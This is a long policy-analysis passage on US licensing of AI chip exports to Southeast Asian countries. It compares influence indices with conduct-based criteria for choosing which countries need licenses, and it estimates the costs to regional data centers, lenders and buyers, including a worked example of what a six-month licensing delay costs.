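Doublethink Lab, a research organization in Taiwan, publishes a worldwide alternative called the China Index. *Is Canada Ready for How Beijing Operates?* (Wu, 2026) explains how it works. Local experts answer 99 questions about their country, eleven in each of nine domains, such as the media, the military, technology and law enforcement. Of these, 47 are yes-or-no questions scored 4 or 0, 48 are graded from 0 to 4, and the remaining four concern the country's foreign policy. A country's score is its points as a percentage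 of the points available.

The average score across the 101 countries in the 2024 China Index was 36.0 percent. Pakistan scored highest at 72.1 percent, followed by Cambodia at 69.0 percent, and Decode39's *China Influence Index* reports that Singapore was third. The Lowy Institute, however, ranks the United States as Singapore's most important outside partner. Both findings can be true, because the Lowy index compares outside powers with one another, while the China Index measures only exposure to China, and a small, open trading country will score high on contact with almost everyone. But a regulator's choice between the two indices would determine whether Singapore was treated as trusted.

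Other scores would be awkward for any country rule:

| Country | Score (percent) | Rank of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 69.0 | 2 |
| Canada | 48.5 | 19 |
| Germany | 47.5 | 22 |
| Taiwan | 44.5 | 31 |
| Russia | 43.9 | 35 |
| United States | 43.3 | 38 |
| India | 14.1 | 93 |

A cutoff at the index's world average would class the United States as under Chinese influence. The cutoff would have to be above 48.5 to leave out Canada, but that would also leave out Russia, which scores well below 48.5. The index doesn't cover Laos.

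*How (not) to measure China's autocratic influence*, by the political scientists Pelke and Kinzelbach, gives several reasons for odd results like these in the 2022 edition. Every question has the same weight, so an act of censorship counts as much as the availability of Chinese state media. Experts scoring different countries may apply different standards, and the index doesn't correct for this. Experts can also skip a question if they have no data, which changes the number of points available. Britain scored 23 out of 40 on academia, or 57.5 percent, with one question skipped. Its score would have been 52 percent if the missing answer had earned 0 points and 61 percent if it had earned 4. If a country is near a legal cutoff, one skipped question could therefore move it across.

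Changes between editions cause a similar problem. The average for the society domain rose by 12.2 points from 2022 to 2024, partly because Doublethink Lab moved a question about Chinese-owned social media into it from the technology domain. Such revisions are normal in research, but a rule based on domain scores would have changed countries' status even if the countries themselves had done nothing.

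Doublethink Lab is based in Taiwan and has an openly pro-democracy mission, and the Australian defense department funded the Lowy index. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong, but a Malaysian minister would quickly cite both as evidence of bias.

### UN votes, trade shares and opinion surveys

Simpler statistics don't rely on the experts' judgment, but they are still hard to interpret. The *Anatomy of Choice Alignment Index* (2025), from the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, scores ten Southeast Asian countries on each of its indicators from 0 (aligned with China) to 100 (aligned with the United States).

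In UN General Assembly votes from 1995 to 2023, all ten countries voted more like China than like the United States. Their scores run from 18 for Laos to 30 for Singapore. The Philippines, a US treaty ally, scores 29 and so votes much like a one-party communist state, mainly because the United States often votes in a small minority on questions unrelated to China. A cutoff at the midpoint would count all ten countries as under Chinese influence.

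Import and export scores can point in opposite directions. Cambodia scores 7 on imports, so it buys far more from China than from the United States, but 74 on exports, the score most tilted toward the United States in the group. Singapore scores 47 on imports and 33 on exports. A rule based on imports would therefore treat Cambodia as riskier than Singapore, while a rule based on exports would do the reverse. Malaysia and Singapore both score a neutral 50 on debt because they owe nothing to either China or the United States.

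A regulator could also just ask people in the region. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore does this every year with officials, academics and business people. In the 2024 survey, according to IPS Commons' *Which country has greater influence in South-east Asia*, 59.5 percent named China as the most influential economic power and 14.3 percent named the United States. On political influence the figures were 43.9 and 25.8 percent. But the country they trusted most was Japan, so they didn't necessarily like the influence they described. Patton and colleagues also see "a circular logic" in such polls, where a country counts as influential because people say it is. (Their own index uses one question from the ISEAS survey, though as only one indicator of 60.)

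### Eight countries under four criteria

The table applies one influence criterion and one conduct criterion to eight countries. The first is whether China or the United States scores higher in the Lowy index, and the second is publicly known action against the diversion of AI chips.

| Country | Embargoed or a foreign adversary? | In Pax Silica, June 2026? | More influential, 2025 | Known action on AI chips | On the November 2026 list? |
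|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | Yes | United States | Fraud charges, joint inspection of Megaspeed | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | No | China | Export permit, airport seizure | Yes |
| Thailand | No | No | China | Promise of closer checks | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | No | China | Raid at the FBI's request | Yes |
| Vietnam | No | No | China | No well-known case | No, but in D:1 |
| Philippines | No | Yes | United States | No well-known case | No |
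| Cambodia | No, since November 2025 | No | China | No well-known case | No, but in D:1 |
| Laos | No | No | China | No well-known case | No, but in D:1 |

Chips bound for a D:1 country also need a license, so the Philippines is the only one of the eight countries that can still buy them without one. The influence criterion matches this split surprisingly well, since six of the other seven countries meet it and the Philippines does not.

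D:1 leaves out Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters and Nvidia books much of its revenue. A test that omits the region's main distribution center isn't much use against smuggling. The match for other countries is probably a coincidence, because D:1 goes back to Cold War controls on communist countries, and communist parties still govern Vietnam and Laos.

The influence criterion would also cover several countries that the United States wants as partners. Thailand is a treaty ally. Vietnam has disputes with China in the South China Sea and in 2023 raised its ties with the United States to the highest level it offers. Indonesia and Malaysia have negotiated trade agreements that would align them with US export controls. Telling these governments that they need licenses because China has too much influence over them would offend them more than citing smuggling through their ports,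 and the claim would be harder to prove.

A test based on Pax Silica membership would also clear Singapore and flag the other six countries. It would treat Malaysia, a huge data center market with a documented smuggling route, the same as Laos, which buys few AI chips.

On public evidence, chip diversion seems more closely linked to trade volume than to Chinese political influence. Smugglers need warehouses, frequent flights and a large legal trade to hide their shipments in. Singapore and Malaysia have more of these than Cambodia and Laos, where Chinese influence is greatest relative to American influence. This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only eight countries and investigators look mostly where the chips are. Still, anyone who proposes to base licensing on Chinese influence ought to explain why the countries with the most of it don't have the most diversion cases.

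### The case for looking at influence anyway

The best reason to consider Chinese influence is that a government's past good conduct does not guarantee its future conduct. A government can cooperate for years while the stakes are low, then stop when China pressures it. By the time its conduct has visibly changed, the chips may already be gone.

China has sent internal security forces to several Southeast Asian countries, including Burma, Cambodia and Thailand. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says that this helps those countries' leaders stay in power and gives China a foothold inside their security services, which it can use to limit what the countries do abroad. A police chief whose position depends on Chinese help may be reluctant to raid a well-connected Chinese company's warehouse.

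That mechanism is plausible, and it involves the agencies that would handle enforcement. A relevant influence criterion would cover influence over those agencies and leave out films and tourists. For example, BIS could ask whether Chinese officers work inside a country's police or customs service, or whether the government has dropped a case after a complaint from Beijing. These facts are hard to collect, though, and much of the evidence would be secret.

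China Index data suggest that governments under more pressure from China, such as sanctions and threats, don't on average side with it more. Across the index's 101 countries, Wu found a correlation of −0.07, or practically none, between pressure and alignment with Chinese positions. The correlation between alignment and exposure to China, such as trade and social ties, was 0.76.

These correlations don't establish what causes countries to align with China. Governments that already agree with China may seek more trade with it, and China may threaten mainly the countries that resist it. But if exposure is what matters, an influence criterion again has the problem raised by Germany, because exposure is largely ordinary commerce, and the United States has plenty of that with China too.

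### The case for judging conduct

A government can't do much within a few years to change the share of its imports that comes from China. Vietnam gets 39 percent of its imports from China, up from 27 percent in 2017, and its factories need them. But it could pass a law on reexports within a year and let US inspectors into a data center within a week. It would have more reason to take these steps, and less reason to complain, if the criterion were based on conduct rather than influence.

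Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make a related point about tiers, which is that a visible way up would weaken the impression that US policy means to shut out the Global South for good. Conduct criteria would provide that almost automatically, provided that they measure things a government controls. Four seem practical:

- whether its law lets officers stop AI chips from leaving without permission
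- what share of the US inspections requested in a year went ahead, and how long they took to arrange
- whether it investigates credible reports of diversion, including those that the United States sends it
- whether it shares import and export records for AI servers

The number of prosecutions shouldn't be an indicator. The table shows known action against diversion in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and at least a promise of it in Thailand. All four are on BIS's list, while the Philippines, which has no well-known case, isn't. The number of cases depends on both how much smuggling there is and how hard the government looks for it, so a count can make a careful government look worse than an idle one. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in November that the country was still investigating Megaspeed, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export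 rules*, and that investigation shouldn't count against Singapore.

On the four measures, Malaysia would score well on its export permit and poorly on its import records. Singapore would score well on investigations, but its law doesn't treat a breach of US chip controls as an offense in itself. Thailand and Indonesia have the weakest legal tools of the four countries. BIS doesn't publish how often each country lets US inspectors in.

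This approach is hard to apply to the Philippines, a US treaty ally with no record on AI chips. Shipments there would need licenses if a country had to prove good conduct to avoid them. If BIS instead had to prove bad conduct, the Philippines would stay off the list until smugglers had already moved there. BIS could address this by judging a country's conduct only once its imports of AI chips pass some volume. It would then also not have to assess countries that import few of them, such as Laos.

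Governments can fake good conduct by passing a law and never using it, or by scheduling every inspection for a day when the building is in order. Measures of conduct also depend on American behavior, since a country can't complete inspections that BIS lacks the staff to request, and Singapore says US agencies were slow to help with its investigation. Inspectors can work on these problems, but inspections can't improve the weight assigned to cultural influence.

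### How the EU judges countries

The European Union has also had to judge countries in its rules on technology suppliers such as Huawei. In January 2020, its members agreed on a "toolbox" for 5G networks under which each of them should restrict high-risk suppliers. The underlying risk assessment covers how likely a foreign government is to interfere with a supplier, based on the supplier's ownership and links to that government, the country's laws, and whether there are democratic checks on what the state can demand.

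The toolbox names no country, and members have applied it unevenly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate countries as cybersecurity concerns for the whole EU and then restrict suppliers based in or controlled from those countries. The proposed grounds include laws that make companies report software flaws to the state, a lack of independent courts to correct abuses, and evidence of cyberattacks from the country's territory.

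These criteria are easier to defend than an influence score because they refer to statutes and incidents that both sides can argue about. But they apply to the government that might give a supplier orders, so for chips they would identify China, which the United States already restricts. They wouldn't help much with Malaysia, where the worry is that the government won't find out that a data center is serving Beijing, or won't act, rather than that Malaysian law will require it.

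BIS could still take the two steps separately, as the Commission would, by first judging the country on stated grounds and then working out which companies that decision affects. The November rule did both at once, without stating the grounds.

### Getting on and off the list

Conduct criteria can change a government's behavior only if it knows what BIS has counted against it. BIS could publish a short annual file on each country, listing the number of inspections, missing chips, and requests for help that went unanswered for more than 90 days. These files would also let outsiders check whether BIS treats similar countries alike, which courts mostly can't do.

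Giving notice is harder because a public warning gives smugglers a reason to hurry, but a government should still have a chance to respond before it is put on a list. The EU can safely give warnings under its rules on illegal fishing, which are otherwise a good model. It gives a country a "yellow card" with a list of faults and time to fix them, and bans its fish only if it fails to fix them. Thailand got a yellow card in 2015, rewrote its fishing laws and began tracking its boats, and the EU withdrew the card in 2019. Vietnam got one in 2017 and still had it eight years later. The method can work, but a warning can drag on if it has no deadline.

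A smuggler could use a few months of warning to stockpile chips, which a fishing fleet can't do with fish. BIS could instead impose the license requirement on the day it publishes the file, give the government 90 days to respond, and then confirm or drop the listing in writing. Honest buyers would lose some time if BIS turned out to be wrong, but that delay is tolerable if BIS approves most applications in the meantime.

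BIS already sets deadlines of this kind for individual companies. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government blocks a US inspection for 60 days, BIS can begin putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin the process of adding the company to the Entity List. In August 2023, after inspections had gone ahead, BIS removed 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List. If a conduct rule can get inspectors into companies in China, it should have a fair chance of doing so in Malaysia.

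The November rule has no test for taking a country off the list. Periodic review would give countries that improve a way off it. A listing could expire after two years unless BIS renewed it with new evidence, which would put the burden on BIS rather than the country. A country that met the four measures for a year could ask for an earlier decision. BIS might also relax the requirement in steps, perhaps starting with a presumption of approval, which would make mistakes easier to correct.

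Published criteria, written assessments and yearly reviews would not keep politics out of these decisions. The State Department's annual report on human trafficking has all three. In 2015, the department moved Malaysia up from the report's lowest tier while the United States was negotiating a Pacific trade agreement with it. US law restricted trade deals with lowest-tier countries. Reuters reported that senior officials had overruled the department's own trafficking experts on several countries' ratings. Congress could make this harder for chips by requiring the Secretary to explain in writing any decision that departs from the measures, though the Secretary could still overrule them for the sake of a trade deal.

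## What licensing costs trade and investment in Southeast Asia

The license requirement applies to every honest buyer in the listed countries, however fairly BIS chooses those countries. These buyers may have to wait for chips, and may lose business to American competitors that don't. Data centers in the region may also lose Chinese customers, or turn to Chinese chips. By early December the November rule had been in force for less than three weeks, so the evidence is mostly forecasts, bankers' questions and BIS's record on other licenses. Many of the forecasters have a financial stake in the industry.

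### How big the business is

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Some of its 117 approved projects are running and others are under construction, Malaysiakini reports. Investment totals like this often include money companies have promised but not yet spent, so the buildings and machines now in Malaysia may be worth much less.

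Figures for the other three countries measure different things. Thailand this year approved a single TikTok project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion), Yicai Global reports. In Indonesia, Zankore, a new cloud company, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September to pay for Nvidia-powered computing. Singapore had about 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2024, according to its regulator. Singapore limits new construction because land and power are scarce, which is one reason so many companies have built across the strait in Johor.

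Yicai Global also cites a Chinese research institute that expects sales of computing services in Southeast Asia to pass $10 billion in 2026. That is far less than the $100 billion of investment in Malaysia alone, which suggests that investors are building well ahead of demand. If so, the industry would struggle to absorb a loss of customers.

### Landlords, tenants and banks

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) gives the fullest account of who owns these data centers. Garcia Herrero is an economist at the French bank Natixis, which has a financial interest in the subject as one of Zankore's lenders. A lender would normally want to play down the danger to its loans, but Garcia Herrero doesn't.

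Companies built 16 percent of Southeast Asia's live data center capacity for their own use, compared with 48 percent in the United States. The rest of the region's capacity is colocation, in which a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all four. Two other operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the top ten's capacity and depend on China mainly through one customer, TikTok's parent ByteDance.

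In colocation, the tenant usually buys the chips, so the tenant's nationality matters more than the landlord's to whether a shipment needs a license. The five-country rule may have little effect on a Malaysian landlord whose tenant is Microsoft.

Colocation companies in the region also rely mainly on bank loans, while the big American technology companies can use their own cash and sell bonds. Banks have lent Southeast Asian data centers $48 billion in syndicated loans (large loans that several banks share) since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31 percent of that, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. A project can therefore stall because a bank in Singapore is worried about a license, even if BIS would have granted it.

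### How much of the demand is Chinese

Nobody publishes figures on how much of this capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live capacity in the four listed Southeast Asian countries has a known link to China, through its owner or its tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, that share is more than 45 percent. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across the four countries would be 63 percent.

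Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) gives the same two numbers as a range, "approximately 32-63%". The range isn't a margin of error, because the upper number counts every unidentified tenant as Chinese. That seems unlikely, so the true figure is probably closer to the lower number.

Even 32 percent probably overstates how much business the November rule threatens. Data center capacity is normally measured in electrical power, so it includes ordinary servers that need no license. It also includes machines that choose videos for TikTok users, which BIS exempts as recommender systems.

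### Waiting for BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives the most favorable picture of licensing. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, within the legal benchmark of 90.

Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, compare that with an average of 38 days in 2023. Her July letter blames the bureau's current leaders for the slowdown, but BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all of it happened before they arrived. Her criticism is stronger for applications that BIS hasn't decided. The letter cites reports that BIS is holding some routine applications indefinitely, and an average of processed applications leaves these out.

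Exporters report longer waits for licenses. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report on TTNews, includes figures the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members on chip licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain. The think tank CSIS surveyed 31 technology exporters early in 2026 for its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

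| Source of the figure | Period | Applications | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Fiscal 2023 | All | 38 (average) |
| BIS | 2024 | All | 60 (average) |
| BIS | 2025 | All | 62 (average) |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | First half of 2025 | Chips for allies | 76 (average) |
| CSIS | Early 2026 | Seven exporters without China as a main market | 135 (median) |
| CSIS | Early 2026 | Twenty exporters with China as a main market | 210 (median) |

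A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips bound for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If that is right, the 76-day average comes from unusually difficult cases. The sample of seven exporters is also very small. CSIS distributed its survey through the industry's trade associations and warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

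*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026) found that 66 percent of companies in a July survey had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent for one to two years. The survey was for the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, and much of it concerns sales there. CSIS's respondents said BIS seemed to be holding applications for China until BIS leaders settled their policy. There is no sign yet of a similar hold on applications for Malaysia.

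Two to five months seems a fair guess for how long an ordinary Malaysian buyer would wait for a license, though it could be much longer. Refusal has been less of a risk than delay. BIS denied only 2 percent of 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, according to the shipping news site Marine Link. But that figure covers all goods and countries, and current officials say they have ended the "rubber-stamping" of licenses.

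### Can BIS handle the extra applications?

BIS's licensing arm had 218 positions in fiscal 2024, only one more than in 2013, while its enforcement arm had grown by 76 positions to 247, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the licensing arm's employees have since left, including the director in charge of chip licensing and, according to people familiar with the bureau, at least 15 licensing officers. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement.

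Several people told Bloomberg that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, also insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license. The person familiar with the bureau's operations replied that closer control hadn't caused a backlog, and said BIS processed fewer licenses in 2025 because applications fell 15 percent and the government shut down for 43 days. The bureau hoped to add 100 staff by July 2026.

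New applications from the five countries would all go to the BIS officers who understand AI chips, and many would raise hard questions about ownership. That may be a bigger problem than the number of applications. BIS handles about 120 a day, so even a thousand more a year would add only about 3 percent.

Inspections are a tighter limit. In fiscal 2025, BIS carried out 54 pre-license checks worldwide, about one a week, and 1,786 checks after shipment. If it wants to inspect Malaysian data centers before approving their chips, it will have to do far more pre-license checks or make applicants wait. Approving applications based on paperwork alone would be faster, but easier for front companies to exploit.

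Small buyers will probably find the process hardest. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. A large chipmaker can afford that, but a server distributor in Penang may not.

### What a six-month delay costs a 3-megawatt data center

Suppose the operator in Johor has finished a building for 2,000 H100s, and BIS then takes six months to approve the shipment. The example uses these assumptions, which are round numbers rather than measurements:

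- The chips and their servers cost $50 million, due on delivery, and last four years.
- The building cost $30 million and uses 3 megawatts when the chips are running.
- The operator borrows all the money at 8 percent a year.
- Staff, security and reserved power cost $150,000 a month.
- Customers rent the chips for 70 percent of the time, at $2 per chip per hour.
- Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

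If the chips had arrived on time, the first six months would have looked like this:

| Item | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from customers | 2,000 × 4,380 hours × 70% × $2 | 12.3 |
| Electricity | 3,000 kW × 4,380 hours × $0.10 | −1.3 |
| Interest on the building | $30 million × 8% ÷ 2 | −1.2 |
| Staff, security and reserved power | $150,000 × 6 | −0.9 |
| Interest on the chips | $50 million × 8% ÷ 2 | −2.0 |
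| Wear on the chips | $50 million ÷ 8 | −6.3 |
| **Profit** | | **0.6** |

While the operator waits, it still pays $2.1 million for the building and staff, and it loses $0.6 million of profit. The delay costs $2.7 million, or about 3 percent of the $80 million project. This is less than the $12.3 million of missing rent because the operator hasn't yet paid for the chips or worn them out.

But that assumes the chips are worth as much when they arrive late. If newer chips will make H100s impossible to rent out after a certain date, the operator also loses six months of their useful life, which adds $6.3 million and brings the total to about $9 million, or 11 percent of the project. If the main customer also leaves and the operator needs another six months to replace it, the total is about $20 million.

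A wait of 62 days, BIS's average, would cost between $0.9 million and $3 million, about a third as much as a six-month wait. The operator could avoid most of that cost by applying before the building is finished. Eighty-five percent of the companies in CSIS's survey already allow for licensing delays when they plan sales. A predictable delay is therefore fairly cheap, and BIS could save buyers a lot of money by telling them how long to expect.

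The uncertainty seems to be doing more damage so far. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that Zankore's lenders, which include Citigroup and Singapore's United Overseas Bank, are asking whether the chips can legally be shipped to Indonesia and considering what happens if the US delays, denies or withdraws a license. Efforts to bring more banks into the loan have stalled, and Zankore hasn't drawn any of the money.

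Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may require proof of a US license before they release money for chips. That could leave a new company stuck, because it needs a firm order to get the license, the license to get the loan, and the loan to pay for the order. An established operator with its own cash can avoid this problem more easily, so licensing may favor big companies over new ones, whatever their nationality.

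### The advantage for American cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can avoid the wait under the rule's exclusion for US companies. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier environment. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries* (2026) adds that some corporate customers may move to American clouds for more certain access to the latest chips. Much of that article relies on one unnamed person in the Thai technology industry, who may well work for a competitor of the American cloud providers.

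The example suggests the advantage is large. The Johor operator makes a profit of $0.6 million every six months, so a $2.7 million delay costs it more than two years of profit. A nearby American competitor with the same costs would lose nothing. A more profitable operator could absorb the loss more easily, but it would still have to explain to customers why its chips were late.

Japanese companies get no exclusion either. If they decide it is safest to serve Malaysian customers from Osaka, Malaysia loses the investment even though BIS does not object to the investor.

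Taking on an American partner doesn't solve the problem. Nvidia is developing Zankore with Nokia and the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, but the lenders are still asking about licenses. An American minority shareholder doesn't change a company's status, because the exclusion depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

The exclusion may also affect who buys the operators that US private equity firms want to sell. An operator that has an American ultimate parent and buys its own chips might qualify for the exclusion today but lose it if sold to a Singaporean company. An American buyer could therefore afford to pay more than a Singaporean one.

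The exclusion makes the rule less harmful to companies that only use computing power. A Thai bank that can't rent new Nvidia chips from a local operator may be able to rent them from Amazon in Bangkok. It may pay more, and it might have preferred to keep its customers' data with a local supplier, but it won't have to do without AI. Most of the cost falls on Thai and Malaysian cloud companies, which is awkward for the US government because it has asked both countries' governments for help against smuggling.

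American companies still face licensing questions when their customers are Chinese. PaleBlueDot, a California cloud company, is seeking about $600 million for a data center in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. AsiaOne reports that lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot needs a license, although South Korea isn't on the five-country list.

### Losing Chinese customers

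Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing power rented overseas makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of that demand is for Southeast Asia, so the region would supply roughly 15 percent of all the computing power China uses. That figure is very rough, because Garcia Herrero doesn't explain how the institute reached its estimate and nobody outside the companies involved can see the contracts.

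Chinese customers would be hard for the region to replace quickly. An unnamed person in the AI chip industry told Yicai Global that without Chinese demand, Southeast Asia couldn't use all the computing power it produces, and construction would slow down. Yicai Global also describes a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. The company recently asked to extend its loans, but the lenders put off a decision, citing due diligence.

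Licensing's effect on investment in the region depends heavily on ByteDance. Fifteen Chinese banks have pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 percent, of a ByteDance loan that is reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia. The whole loan is about $29.5 billion, more than half as much as all the syndicated data center loans in the region since 2023. If ByteDance cancels its plans, Bridge and DayOne will have a lot of empty space. If it mostly needs machines for TikTok's recommendations, BIS's exemption could let much of the work go ahead.

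The loss of Chinese customers comes from the worldwide control on rentals rather than the five-country list. Even if BIS took Malaysia off the list, a Malaysian data center would still lose Chinese customers that rent on a large scale. Similarly, requiring a license for large shipments to untrusted countries needn't drive away Chinese tenants, unless BIS makes turning them away a condition of the license.

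Losing a lease with a Chinese AI laboratory is a real cost to Malaysia, but it is the result the United States wanted from the control. Neither government wants the accidental losses, such as when a Chinese retailer leaves because its landlord is afraid of the rules, or a Singaporean company can't get space because it has a Chinese investor.

### Would buyers switch to Huawei?

Chipmakers often warn that restrictions will hand the market to Chinese competitors. In Zheng's survey, companies said 82 percent of their pending licenses were for products with comparable foreign alternatives. In CSIS's survey, 88 percent of respondents said foreign competitors made comparable products. But both surveys cover many kinds of technology, and the alternatives to AI chips are unusually weak.

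Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, which is itself no longer new. An operator would therefore need 2.2 to 4 of them to replace each H100. The Johor data center would need 4,400 to 8,000 chips instead of 2,000, along with more space, more networking equipment and engineers who can adapt the customers' software.

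Huawei's Ascend chips are also in short supply. SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that manufactures them, has limited capacity and also has to supply makers of phones and cars. Chinese internet companies need AI chips too, and a person in the industry told Yicai Global that they will keep building with domestic ones even if that means slower progress and lower returns. Selling Ascend chips in Thailand therefore leaves fewer for Chinese laboratories.

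There is little public evidence of Chinese AI chip sales in Southeast Asia. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a project in the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026, then withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. That month, BIS published guidance warning that using advanced Chinese AI chips could break US export rules, since the chips were probably made with American technology. A Malaysian operator that switches to Huawei to avoid needing a US license for American chips could still need one for the Huawei chips. Some sales may have gone unannounced because of this legal risk.

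The most likely early buyers of Chinese chips are Chinese cloud companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei already run AI cloud services in Thailand, and an industry source cited by The Nation Thailand expects Chinese providers there to look at Chinese chips as US ones become harder to get. A Thai hospital could then end up using Huawei's chips by renting from the cheapest cloud provider. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert quoted by Yicai Global, thinks some local operators will consider Chinese chips too, but says the chips "still need time to mature".

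So the risk looks small for the next year or two, but larger if licensing stays slow while Chinese chips improve. In that case, the chipmakers are probably right that lost customers would be slow to come back.

### Reasons to expect smaller losses

Companies in the Asia-Pacific region borrowed $36.9 billion for data centers between January and December 2, 2026, AsiaOne reports, 45 percent more than in 2025. Nearly all of that borrowing came before the November rule, so it doesn't show whether the rule has reduced investment. But investors had known since July 2025 that the United States was considering licenses for Malaysia and Thailand, and that prospect evidently didn't deter them.

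Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders are being more careful but aren't leaving, because lending to the right borrowers is still profitable. Nvidia has also offered some cloud companies guarantees and promised to rent computing power from them, which would reduce the banks' losses if a project failed. The bankers and analysts want the lending to continue, so their reassurances may be as self-interested as chipmakers' warnings.

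American companies may fill some of the gap. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had promised to invest $2.2 billion in Malaysia and $1.7 billion in Indonesia, and Amazon about $9 billion in Singapore and $5 billion in Thailand. The exclusion gives them a reason to build more, and landlords who lose Chinese tenants will have space to offer. But no one has yet announced a large new project because of the rule, and Garcia Herrero lists American companies taking over the vacated space only as something to watch for.

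Licensing probably costs the United States less than it costs the region. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a server that can't go to Johor will go to Texas or Frankfurt instead, at about the same price. US exporters would lose much more if demand weakened and chips went unsold. Malaysia doesn't have that protection, because a data center in Johor still sits empty when its chips are sold elsewhere.
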